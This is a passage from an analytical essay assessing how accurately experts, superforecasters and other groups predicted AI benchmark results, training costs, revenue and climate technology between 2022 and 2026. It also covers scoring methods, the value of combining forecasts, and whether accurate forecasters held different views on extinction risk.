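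The tournament asked for the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), so the resolved questions include an event from July 2025, although most of the questions were about 2024. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Countries enter teams of human students, so an AI cannot win a medal in the ordinary way, but FRI counted gold-level performance as meeting the question.

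Epoch AI considers the result much less informative than the excitement about it suggested. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved before. That year's selection of problems therefore favored the models. If one of the five had been much harder, the same models would have missed gold, and the first AI gold medal would have come in 2026 or later. The forecasts for 2025 would then have looked fine, even though AI's mathematical ability would have been the same.

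Publicly available models were also well behind the experimental ones. The best of them earned slightly less than 40% of the marks in an independent test on the same six problems. These points don't justify the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%, which left very little room for luck, but they do mean that the most dramatic number in the table depends partly on which six problems were chosen.

### Training costs and other measures of progress

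The tournament also asked how much would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million. The experts' median was $60 million according to Hadshar, though other accounts give $65 million. Hadshar's figure covers experts from every field because few AI experts answered the question. About a third of the experts who answered specialized in another field, such as nuclear or biological risk.

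Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million. The record for the most expensive experiment can only rise, so on that estimate the answer for the end of 2024 was at least $60 million. The superforecasters' median was over 40% below that figure, so it was already too low a year before the deadline. The experts' median could be right only if nobody spent more in 2024.

Some of the teams' reasons for expecting low costs were sensible at the time. An older trend implied that the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Costs seemed to have been stuck at about $10 million for several years, so the trend appeared to have broken already. One team pointed out that if it had continued from 2018, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which even the biggest companies couldn't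 afford, so it had to break at some point.

Other reasons have held up less well. One team thought that the "days of 'easy money' may be over", because Meta and Google were cutting costs. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold spending down. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had suggested that very large models would run out of training text, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another team suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon act more sensibly. The teams that expected higher costs pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money that useful AI systems might earn.

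Discussion between the groups seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's post looked up the full results and found that the experts' initial cost forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. After the discussion, the experts lowered theirs a lot and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Both groups ended up expecting the largest run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. Even a rise from $35 million in 2024 to $180 million in 2030 would be growth of only 31% a year, below the 34% to 91% that Epoch AI had projected from past trends.

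FRI mentions other resolved indicators of AI progress without listing them. Two further AI questions had a 2024 date. One was about the lowest price of enough computing power for one billion calculations per second. The estimate available in 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, evidently because the price had fallen further than they expected.

The other question asked how much less computation it would take to train an image classifier than it took to train AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. By 2019 the improvement was 44-fold, or about 72% a year over seven years. One team calculated that the same rate would give a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. The groups' forecasts for 2024 to 2030 implied slower progress, at 23% to 58% a year for the superforecasters and 41% to 70% for the experts. The official record was a web page where outsiders could submit improvements,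 and one team noticed that nobody had submitted any. A low figure there might therefore reflect a lack of submissions rather than slow progress.

### An early assessment in 2023

Steinhardt had an unusual reason to follow these forecasts, since Dan Hendrycks, the first author of both MATH and MMLU, had created the benchmarks as a graduate student in his group. Steinhardt's own contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In 2021, its forecasters predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* shows both results in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

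Hiring other forecasters would not have helped much. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a strong interest in AI, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt thought he would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 he had been surprised that they expected a score of about 50% as early as 2025.

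He registered his forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with those of other groups a year later. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. He ranked the Metaculus crowd first, himself slightly behind, and then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters, in that order.

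His assessment of the two tournament groups was provisional. They had made forecasts for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023, so he used the Metaculus crowd's latest forecast for 2024 in place of the actual results. On that basis, the chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. A well-placed 95th percentile has a 5% chance of being exceeded. He concluded that the experts had sensible medians but were probably overconfident about the extremes, while the superforecasters had probably underestimated progress throughout.

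Steinhardt's ranking of the AI experts above the superforecasters has held up. FRI's later figures also have the experts closer on both tests. The score that Metaculus accepted for MATH was several points above the crowd's 2023 median, so the median, which he used in place of the actual result, was if anything too low. Other work has since repeated the ranking, not always accurately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that both AI experts and superforecasters missed so badly that the results fell in the far right tail of their predictions. Steinhardt used that phrase about the Hypermind forecasters' first year, and he thought the tournament's AI experts had done fairly well.

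### Why the forecasts were too low

Timing explains part of the error. Minerva's result came out about when the first forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suggests that some experts may have heard about it in time. Some superforecasters may also have run out of time to research the question. ChatGPT appeared a month after forecasting closed, and GPT-4 the following spring. Progress on MATH was also very uneven. A single paper raised the record by more than 40 points, and a forecaster who checked a week before that paper would have seen almost no progress.

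The late news about Minerva does little to excuse the final forecasts, because participants had four months to take it into account, and some did. At least one team cited Steinhardt's account of the earlier misses and took it as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts but still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance. A forecast for two years ahead also has to allow for developments that nobody knows about yet. Timing doesn't explain why the two groups' final forecasts were so different either, because by then both groups had been reading the same arguments.

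Many of the ranges were too narrow. Steinhardt thinks most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the AI experts', but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. The Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance of a result above 95% and a 7% chance of one above 97.5%. The superforecasters' range on MATH, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, was wider than the experts', but the experts did better because their whole forecast was higher.

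Hypermind's software may partly explain this, because it limited how wide forecasters' ranges could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result for him. He did not think it would have saved his MATH forecast, which he called quite poor. XPT participants could make their ranges as wide as they liked, because they gave a value for each of five set percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

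Doubt that fast progress would continue is the reason that best connects the different questions. Teams wrote that a 44-fold improvement is hard to sustain and that such rates usually fall back towards the average. They expected training costs to level off for similar reasons. Such doubt is a good habit on most subjects and one reason superforecasters do well, but it depends on choosing the right comparison. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed after their release. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who started from cases like that would have found Minerva's jump much less surprising and would have expected more to follow.

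The superforecasters may also have lacked the technical knowledge to judge which trends would last. One commenter on Planned Obsolescence's post, whose impression was that superforecasters often deferred to each other, suspected groupthink instead. The experts may also have done better partly because of who signed up. Steinhardt notes that experts willing to register forecasts may be more likely to be right than their colleagues. People who join a tournament on existential risk may also already expect fast progress in AI, and that expectation happened to be right in these two years.

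Experts in the field also underestimated AI progress on some tasks. In a mid-2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily researched questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. In a 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

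The same people overestimated progress in some other areas. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress in robotics and game playing than there was, though they expected too little from language models. In Steinhardt's contest, the Hypermind forecasters predicted a score of 70.4% on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them, and the actual score was somewhat lower. The four outcomes that FRI highlights all involve language or mathematics, where progress was unusually fast. More questions about robots or reliability might have made both groups look less pessimistic about AI progress.

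## Did forecasters go on underestimating AI progress after 2022?

The four misses on AI in the 2022 tournament may reflect a single surprise, so forecasts from 2025 and 2026, made after everyone had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, are a better test of whether people tend to underestimate AI. If the earlier error was mostly bad timing, these later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. Most were still too low, but one group did well on several benchmarks, and some people who expected very fast progress overshot.

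### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025, after running the first survey that summer. Every month, FRI surveys the panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI chose LEAP's experts for their work on AI or its effects, whereas the XPT's organisers had looked for people who studied existential risk. An interest in AI catastrophe is therefore less likely to explain the LEAP experts' forecasts.

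The clearest underestimate so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives forecasts from late 2025 for the best score on the hardest problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

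The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may do worse on later sets than GPT-5.2 did on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Lower scores wouldn't make the forecast right, because the question is about the best score, which will be at least 33%.

A more serious problem, which a reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's post, is that the set had only 15 hard problems. When FRI asked the question, the top four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. The median expert was in effect predicting a rise from one to two. Luck matters a lot on such a short test. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in 20, and companies test many models. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems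 out of 15. The forecast was too low on either figure, but the exact size of the miss doesn't mean much.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is measured on more problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long various software tasks take skilled people. It then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time, called the system's 80% time horizon. A three-hour horizon means the AI can usually do tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the AI itself takes.

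The record horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

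Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had put the doubling time in the recent trend at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Those rates would give 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The panel's longer-range forecasts allow for a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected the first eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

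Todd, who is on the panel, has compared more of its forecasts with what happened. He was more optimistic about progress than most of the panel, and he predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a year) by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The miss was smaller for the share of work tasks that people do with AI. Most forecasts put it at about 4% for the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%.

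The largest miss may turn out to be in research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. LEAP's experts expected faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only 4 percentage points a year. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, though validating the claim may take several years.

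### Experts and superforecasters on the panel

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better. The order was the same in the 2022 tournament, but the gap between experts and superforecasters is now much smaller. On LEAP, the two groups usually make similar forecasts. Where they differed through 2025, the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, though, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on METR's measure, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

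Superforecasters have also revised their views more than experts have. FRI asked panelists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology like electricity and level 9 one like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

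### A survey of forecasts for 2025

People who already expected fast progress did better at forecasting benchmark results. AI Digest, a publication about AI developments, had 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

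| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
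| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the Cybench median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests this was because some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

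These respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The respondents' success makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen progress in mathematics from the evidence available at the time.

By contrast, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and different models had together solved 87%. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, OpenAI has since criticised the benchmark's tests as flawed. If the flaws are more common than Epoch AI thought, they may explain part of the overestimate.

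Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew nearly fivefold. Public concern about technology, by contrast, rose much less than respondents expected.

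Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. Their medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, though they made higher benchmark forecasts. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

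### AI 2027 and progress that came too slowly

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario included many checkable predictions, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) the project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months.

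The figure would be 75% if the authors had averaged the 15 individual predictions, but they preferred to average over categories because seven of the predictions concern computing power. They also had two versions of the predicted METR time horizon. Progress was slightly faster than the central path in their original model, but only 66% as fast as the path on an erroneous graph they had shared.

Some predictions were clearly too fast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The AI Futures Project also rated AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule, largely because it had overestimated that contribution at the start.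 In a reply to readers, it acknowledged that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

Todd describes *AI 2027* as the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. So slower progress in 2025 than the scenario described doesn't show that their medians were too early.

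Kokotajlo responded to the slow year by putting his forecast at around 2030, but he soon moved it earlier. In April 2026 he and his colleagues reported that coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

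Even this group was then surprised by how much AI was speeding up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. But METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than a benchmark score. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move towards faster progress but worries that some people are now overreacting.

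### How far the tendency is established

LEAP's early results probably exaggerate the tendency to underestimate progress. Many of its questions concern the best score by the end of 2026. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as one model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline, so an early check will find mostly underestimates. The 2025 survey's questions all came due at the end of the year, so it doesn't have this problem, and its results were more mixed. Still, LEAP's forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro will remain too low at the deadline, because models have already beaten them.

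The misses on LEAP may share a cause, as those of 2022 did. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or return to the older trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Because misses in the same round can share a cause, it is safer to count rounds of forecasting than questions. In three rounds, Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, most of the AI forecasts that people have highlighted were too low. If each round were equally likely to err in either direction, three low rounds in a row would happen one time in eight.

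The case that forecasters kept underestimating AI progress is strongest for LEAP's typical experts, superforecasters and members of the public, on tests of mathematics and programming where AI started with low scores. Todd thinks he misjudged how such scores rise. He had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain may be a sign that large ones will follow. Most groups also underestimated revenue. There is no such pattern for AI's wider effects. Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

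The evidence does not support the idea that people who already expect fast progress should raise all their forecasts. If every respondent to the 2025 survey had added ten points to each benchmark forecast expressed as a percentage, the medians would have been closer on Cybench and OSWorld but further off on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The total error would have fallen only from about 40 points to 39.

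## Which group was more accurate over all 38 questions?

Neither group was clearly more accurate. In the abstract of its 2025 report, FRI describes "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. According to FRI's summary, the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

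A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. A randomly chosen member of the best group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the worst about 55% of the time.

A large difference in skill between the groups is unlikely, but a moderate one in either direction remains possible. With between 80 and 90 people in each group, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.15, so a measured gap of 0.18 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.48. A study of this size would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.43 or more. These figures understate the uncertainty, because each expert's forecasts count only for questions in one field and some questions share causes.

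Neither group's expected advantage shows up in the totals. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions like these, and the experts were answering on subjects they had studied. The standard for experts was fairly loose, though, so we can infer little from the result about how the leading specialists in each field would have done.

FRI's summary lists the subjects of the 38 questions, from bioweapons to AI benchmarks, but not the number of questions on each. At least seven AI questions had dates in 2024 or 2025: the three benchmarks, the Mathematical Olympiad, the cost of the largest training run, the price of computing power and the efficiency of image classifiers. If all seven are in the set, AI makes up a little under a fifth of it.

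### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. FRI's climate examples are the price of green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air (direct air capture).

| Measure for 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, price per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
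| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts were further off on both. On carbon capture, their error in tonnes was nearly twice the superforecasters', but the two groups were much closer when the error is measured as a ratio. The superforecasters' figure would have to be halved five times to reach the right answer, and the experts' about six times.

Both technologies are at an early stage and rely on government support. Optimists usually expect subsidies to pay for the first plants, companies to learn to build cheaper ones, and lower costs to bring more orders. This can work very well over a decade or two, but forecasting closed at the end of October 2022, which left companies only 26 months to build plants and learn from them before the end of 2024.

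This may be why the errors in AI and climate technology went in opposite directions. A single paper had raised the record on the MATH benchmark by more than 40 points. The amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air cannot jump like that, because it depends on how many machines people have built and switched on. A forecaster who paid more attention to this difference might have been more optimistic about the benchmarks and less so about carbon capture. But two climate questions are too few to establish a general rule about software and hardware.

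### Did the experts understand AI better, or just expect fast progress?

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it stalled. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would get the same pattern without any special understanding of AI.

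The evidence for that explanation is weak. The four highlighted AI results had much the same cause, and the two climate results may also have shared one, so there are only about two separate cases. If the experts had been equally likely to be the more or less optimistic group in each field, they would have been more optimistic in both fields a quarter of the time.

The experts in the two fields were also mostly different people. FRI's comparison uses the AI experts' forecasts on AI and the climate experts' forecasts on climate, so a mistake about hydrogen doesn't directly count against anybody who was right about MATH. There are at least three ways to explain the pattern:

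- The AI experts knew something useful about AI, and the climate experts misjudged their own field.
- Specialists tend to expect too much of whatever they work on, and AI happened to advance fast enough to justify it.
- The tournament attracted experts who expect rapid technological change in general.

FRI could test these explanations with forecasts it already has, if enough experts answered questions outside their own field. If the AI experts also expected very cheap hydrogen, the third explanation would be more plausible. If they were cautious about hydrogen and the climate experts were cautious about AI, that would suggest that experts are enthusiastic about their own field or have real knowledge of it. To distinguish between those two, FRI would need questions on which a field moved more slowly than outsiders expected. Experts with real knowledge should sometimes have given lower forecasts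 than outsiders on these questions and been right, while enthusiasts would again have forecast too high.

The question about training image classifiers might be one such case, since its official record depended on submissions that nobody seemed to be making. If the record hardly changed, the experts' higher forecast would have made them less accurate on this question, even though AI as a whole was advancing quickly. A dozen questions like this could decide which group was more accurate overall, though one wouldn't be enough.

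The forecasters' written reasons are also evidence. If an expert gave a high forecast for MATH because larger models trained on more mathematical text were likely to improve quickly, a reader can check that argument against what happened. This isn't possible if the expert wrote only that AI always surprises people. The teams' shared documents contain many arguments that can be checked, but the documents mix the views of experts and superforecasters.

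There is some evidence that people's general outlook affects their forecasts across subjects. In FRI's 2023 results, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This supports the third explanation only indirectly, because a person can expect fast progress without expecting disaster. Later evidence points slightly the other way, because by spring 2026 the superforecasters on FRI's newer panel expected somewhat faster progress than the experts did on one important measure of AI ability.

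### Why the gap on AI disappears in the total

The four AI questions that FRI highlights are only about a tenth of the 38. If the experts scored half a standard deviation better than the superforecasters on each of those four and the groups tied on the other 34, the experts' average lead over all 38 would be about 0.05 of a single-question standard deviation.

That explanation is slightly incomplete, because people's overall averages vary much less than their scores on single questions. On the scale FRI seems to use, a lead of 0.05 could grow to about 0.3, which is more than the reported gap. If the experts' advantage on AI was that large, the superforecasters must have reduced the gap on other subjects. They were closer on both climate questions, which probably account for some of the reduction.

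The superforecasters may also have scored better on questions about disasters that didn't happen. FRI notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events, none of which occurred. On such a question, whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts on the tournament's main questions about disaster. If they did the same on the short-run questions, they would have scored slightly better on many of them.

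How much those wins count depends on how the scorers combine the questions. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 3% have Brier scores that differ by 0.0008. The AI gold medal did happen, and two forecasters who gave it the two groups' probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, would differ by about 0.12 if it were scored as a yes-or-no question. On raw scores, it would take about 150 questions like the first to offset the gold medal question. If the scorers first put every question on the same scale, a handful could be enough.

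FRI's finding of parity therefore depends on both the mix of subjects and the scoring method. The experts would probably have come out ahead if the set had included 20 questions about AI and two about weapons, and the superforecasters might have if 20 had been about climate technology. The overall average fairly shows which group did better on these 38 questions, but it is a poor guide to which group to ask about AI.

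### The educated public

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That difference is ten times the largest gap between groups in the tournament.

The size of this gap shows that scores on the 38 questions depended partly on forecasting skill. If they had depended only on luck, the public would have done about as well as everyone else. Luck alone therefore can't explain why superforecasters and experts scored about the same.

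It is less clear what the participants were better at, though handling small probabilities is one likely candidate. Somebody who gives a 20% chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.0001 for somebody who said 1%. On a question where every participant said 5% or less, 0.04 is far worse than any participant's score. People who rarely put numbers on unlikely events could fall far behind just by setting those numbers too high, even if they knew as much about the subject.

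Effort is another possible explanation for the gap between tournament participants and the public. Participants had months to work on their answers, a team to argue with and money at stake. A fairer test of talent or knowledge would give the public the same time, information and incentives. Without such a test, we can conclude that selection, practice and effort together produce better forecasts, but not how much each contributes.

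### Two simple algorithms

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. FRI points to the rare events, and to quantities that moved slowly along an existing trend, as reasons for this.

"No change" amounts to a 0% forecast for a rare event, so it gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen. Suppose there are 30 independent questions of this kind, and each event really has a 2% chance of happening. Someone who forecasts 2% every time has every probability right. But there is a 55% chance that none of the events happens, and then that person scores worse than someone who always forecasts 0%, though they would score better if even one event happened. So losing to "no change" over a quiet couple of years is weak evidence of a lack of skill.

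The participants' results on the climate questions are more embarrassing. Unless the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air fell between 2022 and 2024, a no-change forecast must have been between zero and 0.01 million tonnes, which is almost exactly right. The two groups' medians were off by 0.31 and 0.59 million tonnes. The participants had reasons to expect change, but they would have been more accurate if they had ignored them.

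On AI, by contrast, the experts did better than the no-change rule. In October 2022 a no-change forecast for MATH would have been about 50%, the record at the time. The AI experts' median of about 80% was much closer to the result. Participants were too quick to expect change in climate technology, but they expected too little of it in AI.

Extending the trend is the harder of the two rules to beat. For an event that has never happened, it normally gives the same forecast as "no change", so it gets the same perfect score if the event still doesn't happen. It also does well on quantities that rise or fall steadily, where "no change" becomes less accurate over time. A person can beat it only by predicting a change in the trend or a sudden jump. That was possible on the AI benchmark questions, but there were few of them.

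### The median forecast

FRI finds that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual performance by roughly one standard deviation, about the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. This improvement is more than five times the largest gap between participant groups. For accuracy on these 38 questions, combining many forecasts mattered much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

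Combining forecasts works because people's individual mistakes partly cancel. The arithmetic is simplest for an average. Suppose that everyone shares an error $b$, and that individual forecasts also scatter around the group's average with a standard deviation of $s$. If the scatter is independent, then

$$\text{one person's expected squared error} = b^2 + s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{error of the average of } n \text{ people} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

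The superforecasters' median for hydrogen was $3 too low. If the shared error $b$ is 3 and the spread of individual errors $s$ is 2, one person's expected squared error is 13, and averaging 80 people only lowers it to 9.05. If the shared error had been 50 cents, averaging would have cut the squared error from 4.25 to 0.30. A median behaves in much the same way. It removes individual errors but keeps the error most people share, so it couldn't have corrected the forecasts on hydrogen or AI.

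That probably helps to explain why even the combined forecasts did not convincingly beat the algorithms. FRI reports weak evidence that the medians beat "no change" and no such evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. The medians were much more accurate than most individual participants, but the participants probably knew little about these 38 outcomes beyond what extending past trends would have shown.

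Crowds did better in Metaculus's analysis of all the AI forecasts on its website, which found that its combined forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines". Metaculus tested both its ordinary crowd forecast and a version that gives more weight to people with good records and makes the result more extreme. Its finding is compatible with the tournament's results. Metaculus forecasters can update as news arrives, while the tournament's forecasts had been frozen since October 2022. A naive baseline can also be much easier to beat than the current trend, and Metaculus looked only at AI, the field where assuming no change works worst.

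Weighting people by their records might also have improved the tournament's combined forecasts, but only if those records reflected skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured over many questions so that luck matters less. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits helped predict who would do well in forecasting competitions when there was little past performance to go on, but that past performance became the better predictor as more of it accumulated. Many of the tournament's 38 questions were about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely and that didn't happen, and the outcomes of several others were correlated. An individual's score on this set is therefore a much noisier measure of skill than the number of questions suggests.

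## Did the more accurate forecasters hold different views on extinction?

FRI found no sign that the more accurate forecasters held different views on extinction. Comparing superforecasters with experts cannot settle this, because the two groups scored about the same overall. But accuracy also varied among individuals, and the best forecasters might still have estimated the risk differently from the worst.

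The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) divided participants into quartiles by short-run accuracy and compared the quartiles' median estimates of the risks by 2100. It also calculated correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI's summary does not give the coefficients or the number of people included in each one.

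FRI put a 95% bootstrap interval around each quartile's median. If FRI included all 169 participants, each quartile had about 42 people. The bootstrap draws 42 answers at random from those 42, allowing repeats, takes the median, and does this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those medians, or roughly the range from the 15th lowest answer to the 28th lowest. Extinction estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, so those two answers may be far apart, and only a large difference between quartiles would stand out.

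The quartiles mix experts with superforecasters, but the two groups' accuracy was too similar for this to create a misleading correlation. The experts gave higher risk estimates, so if they had also been much more accurate, accuracy would have correlated with worry even if the two were unrelated within each group. The gap in accuracy was only 0.18 standard deviations. Combined with a full standard deviation's difference in risk estimates, that would add only about 0.05 to the correlation. It is also possible that accurate experts were more worried and accurate superforecasters less worried, in which case the two patterns would cancel out.

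### How large a link could the test have missed?

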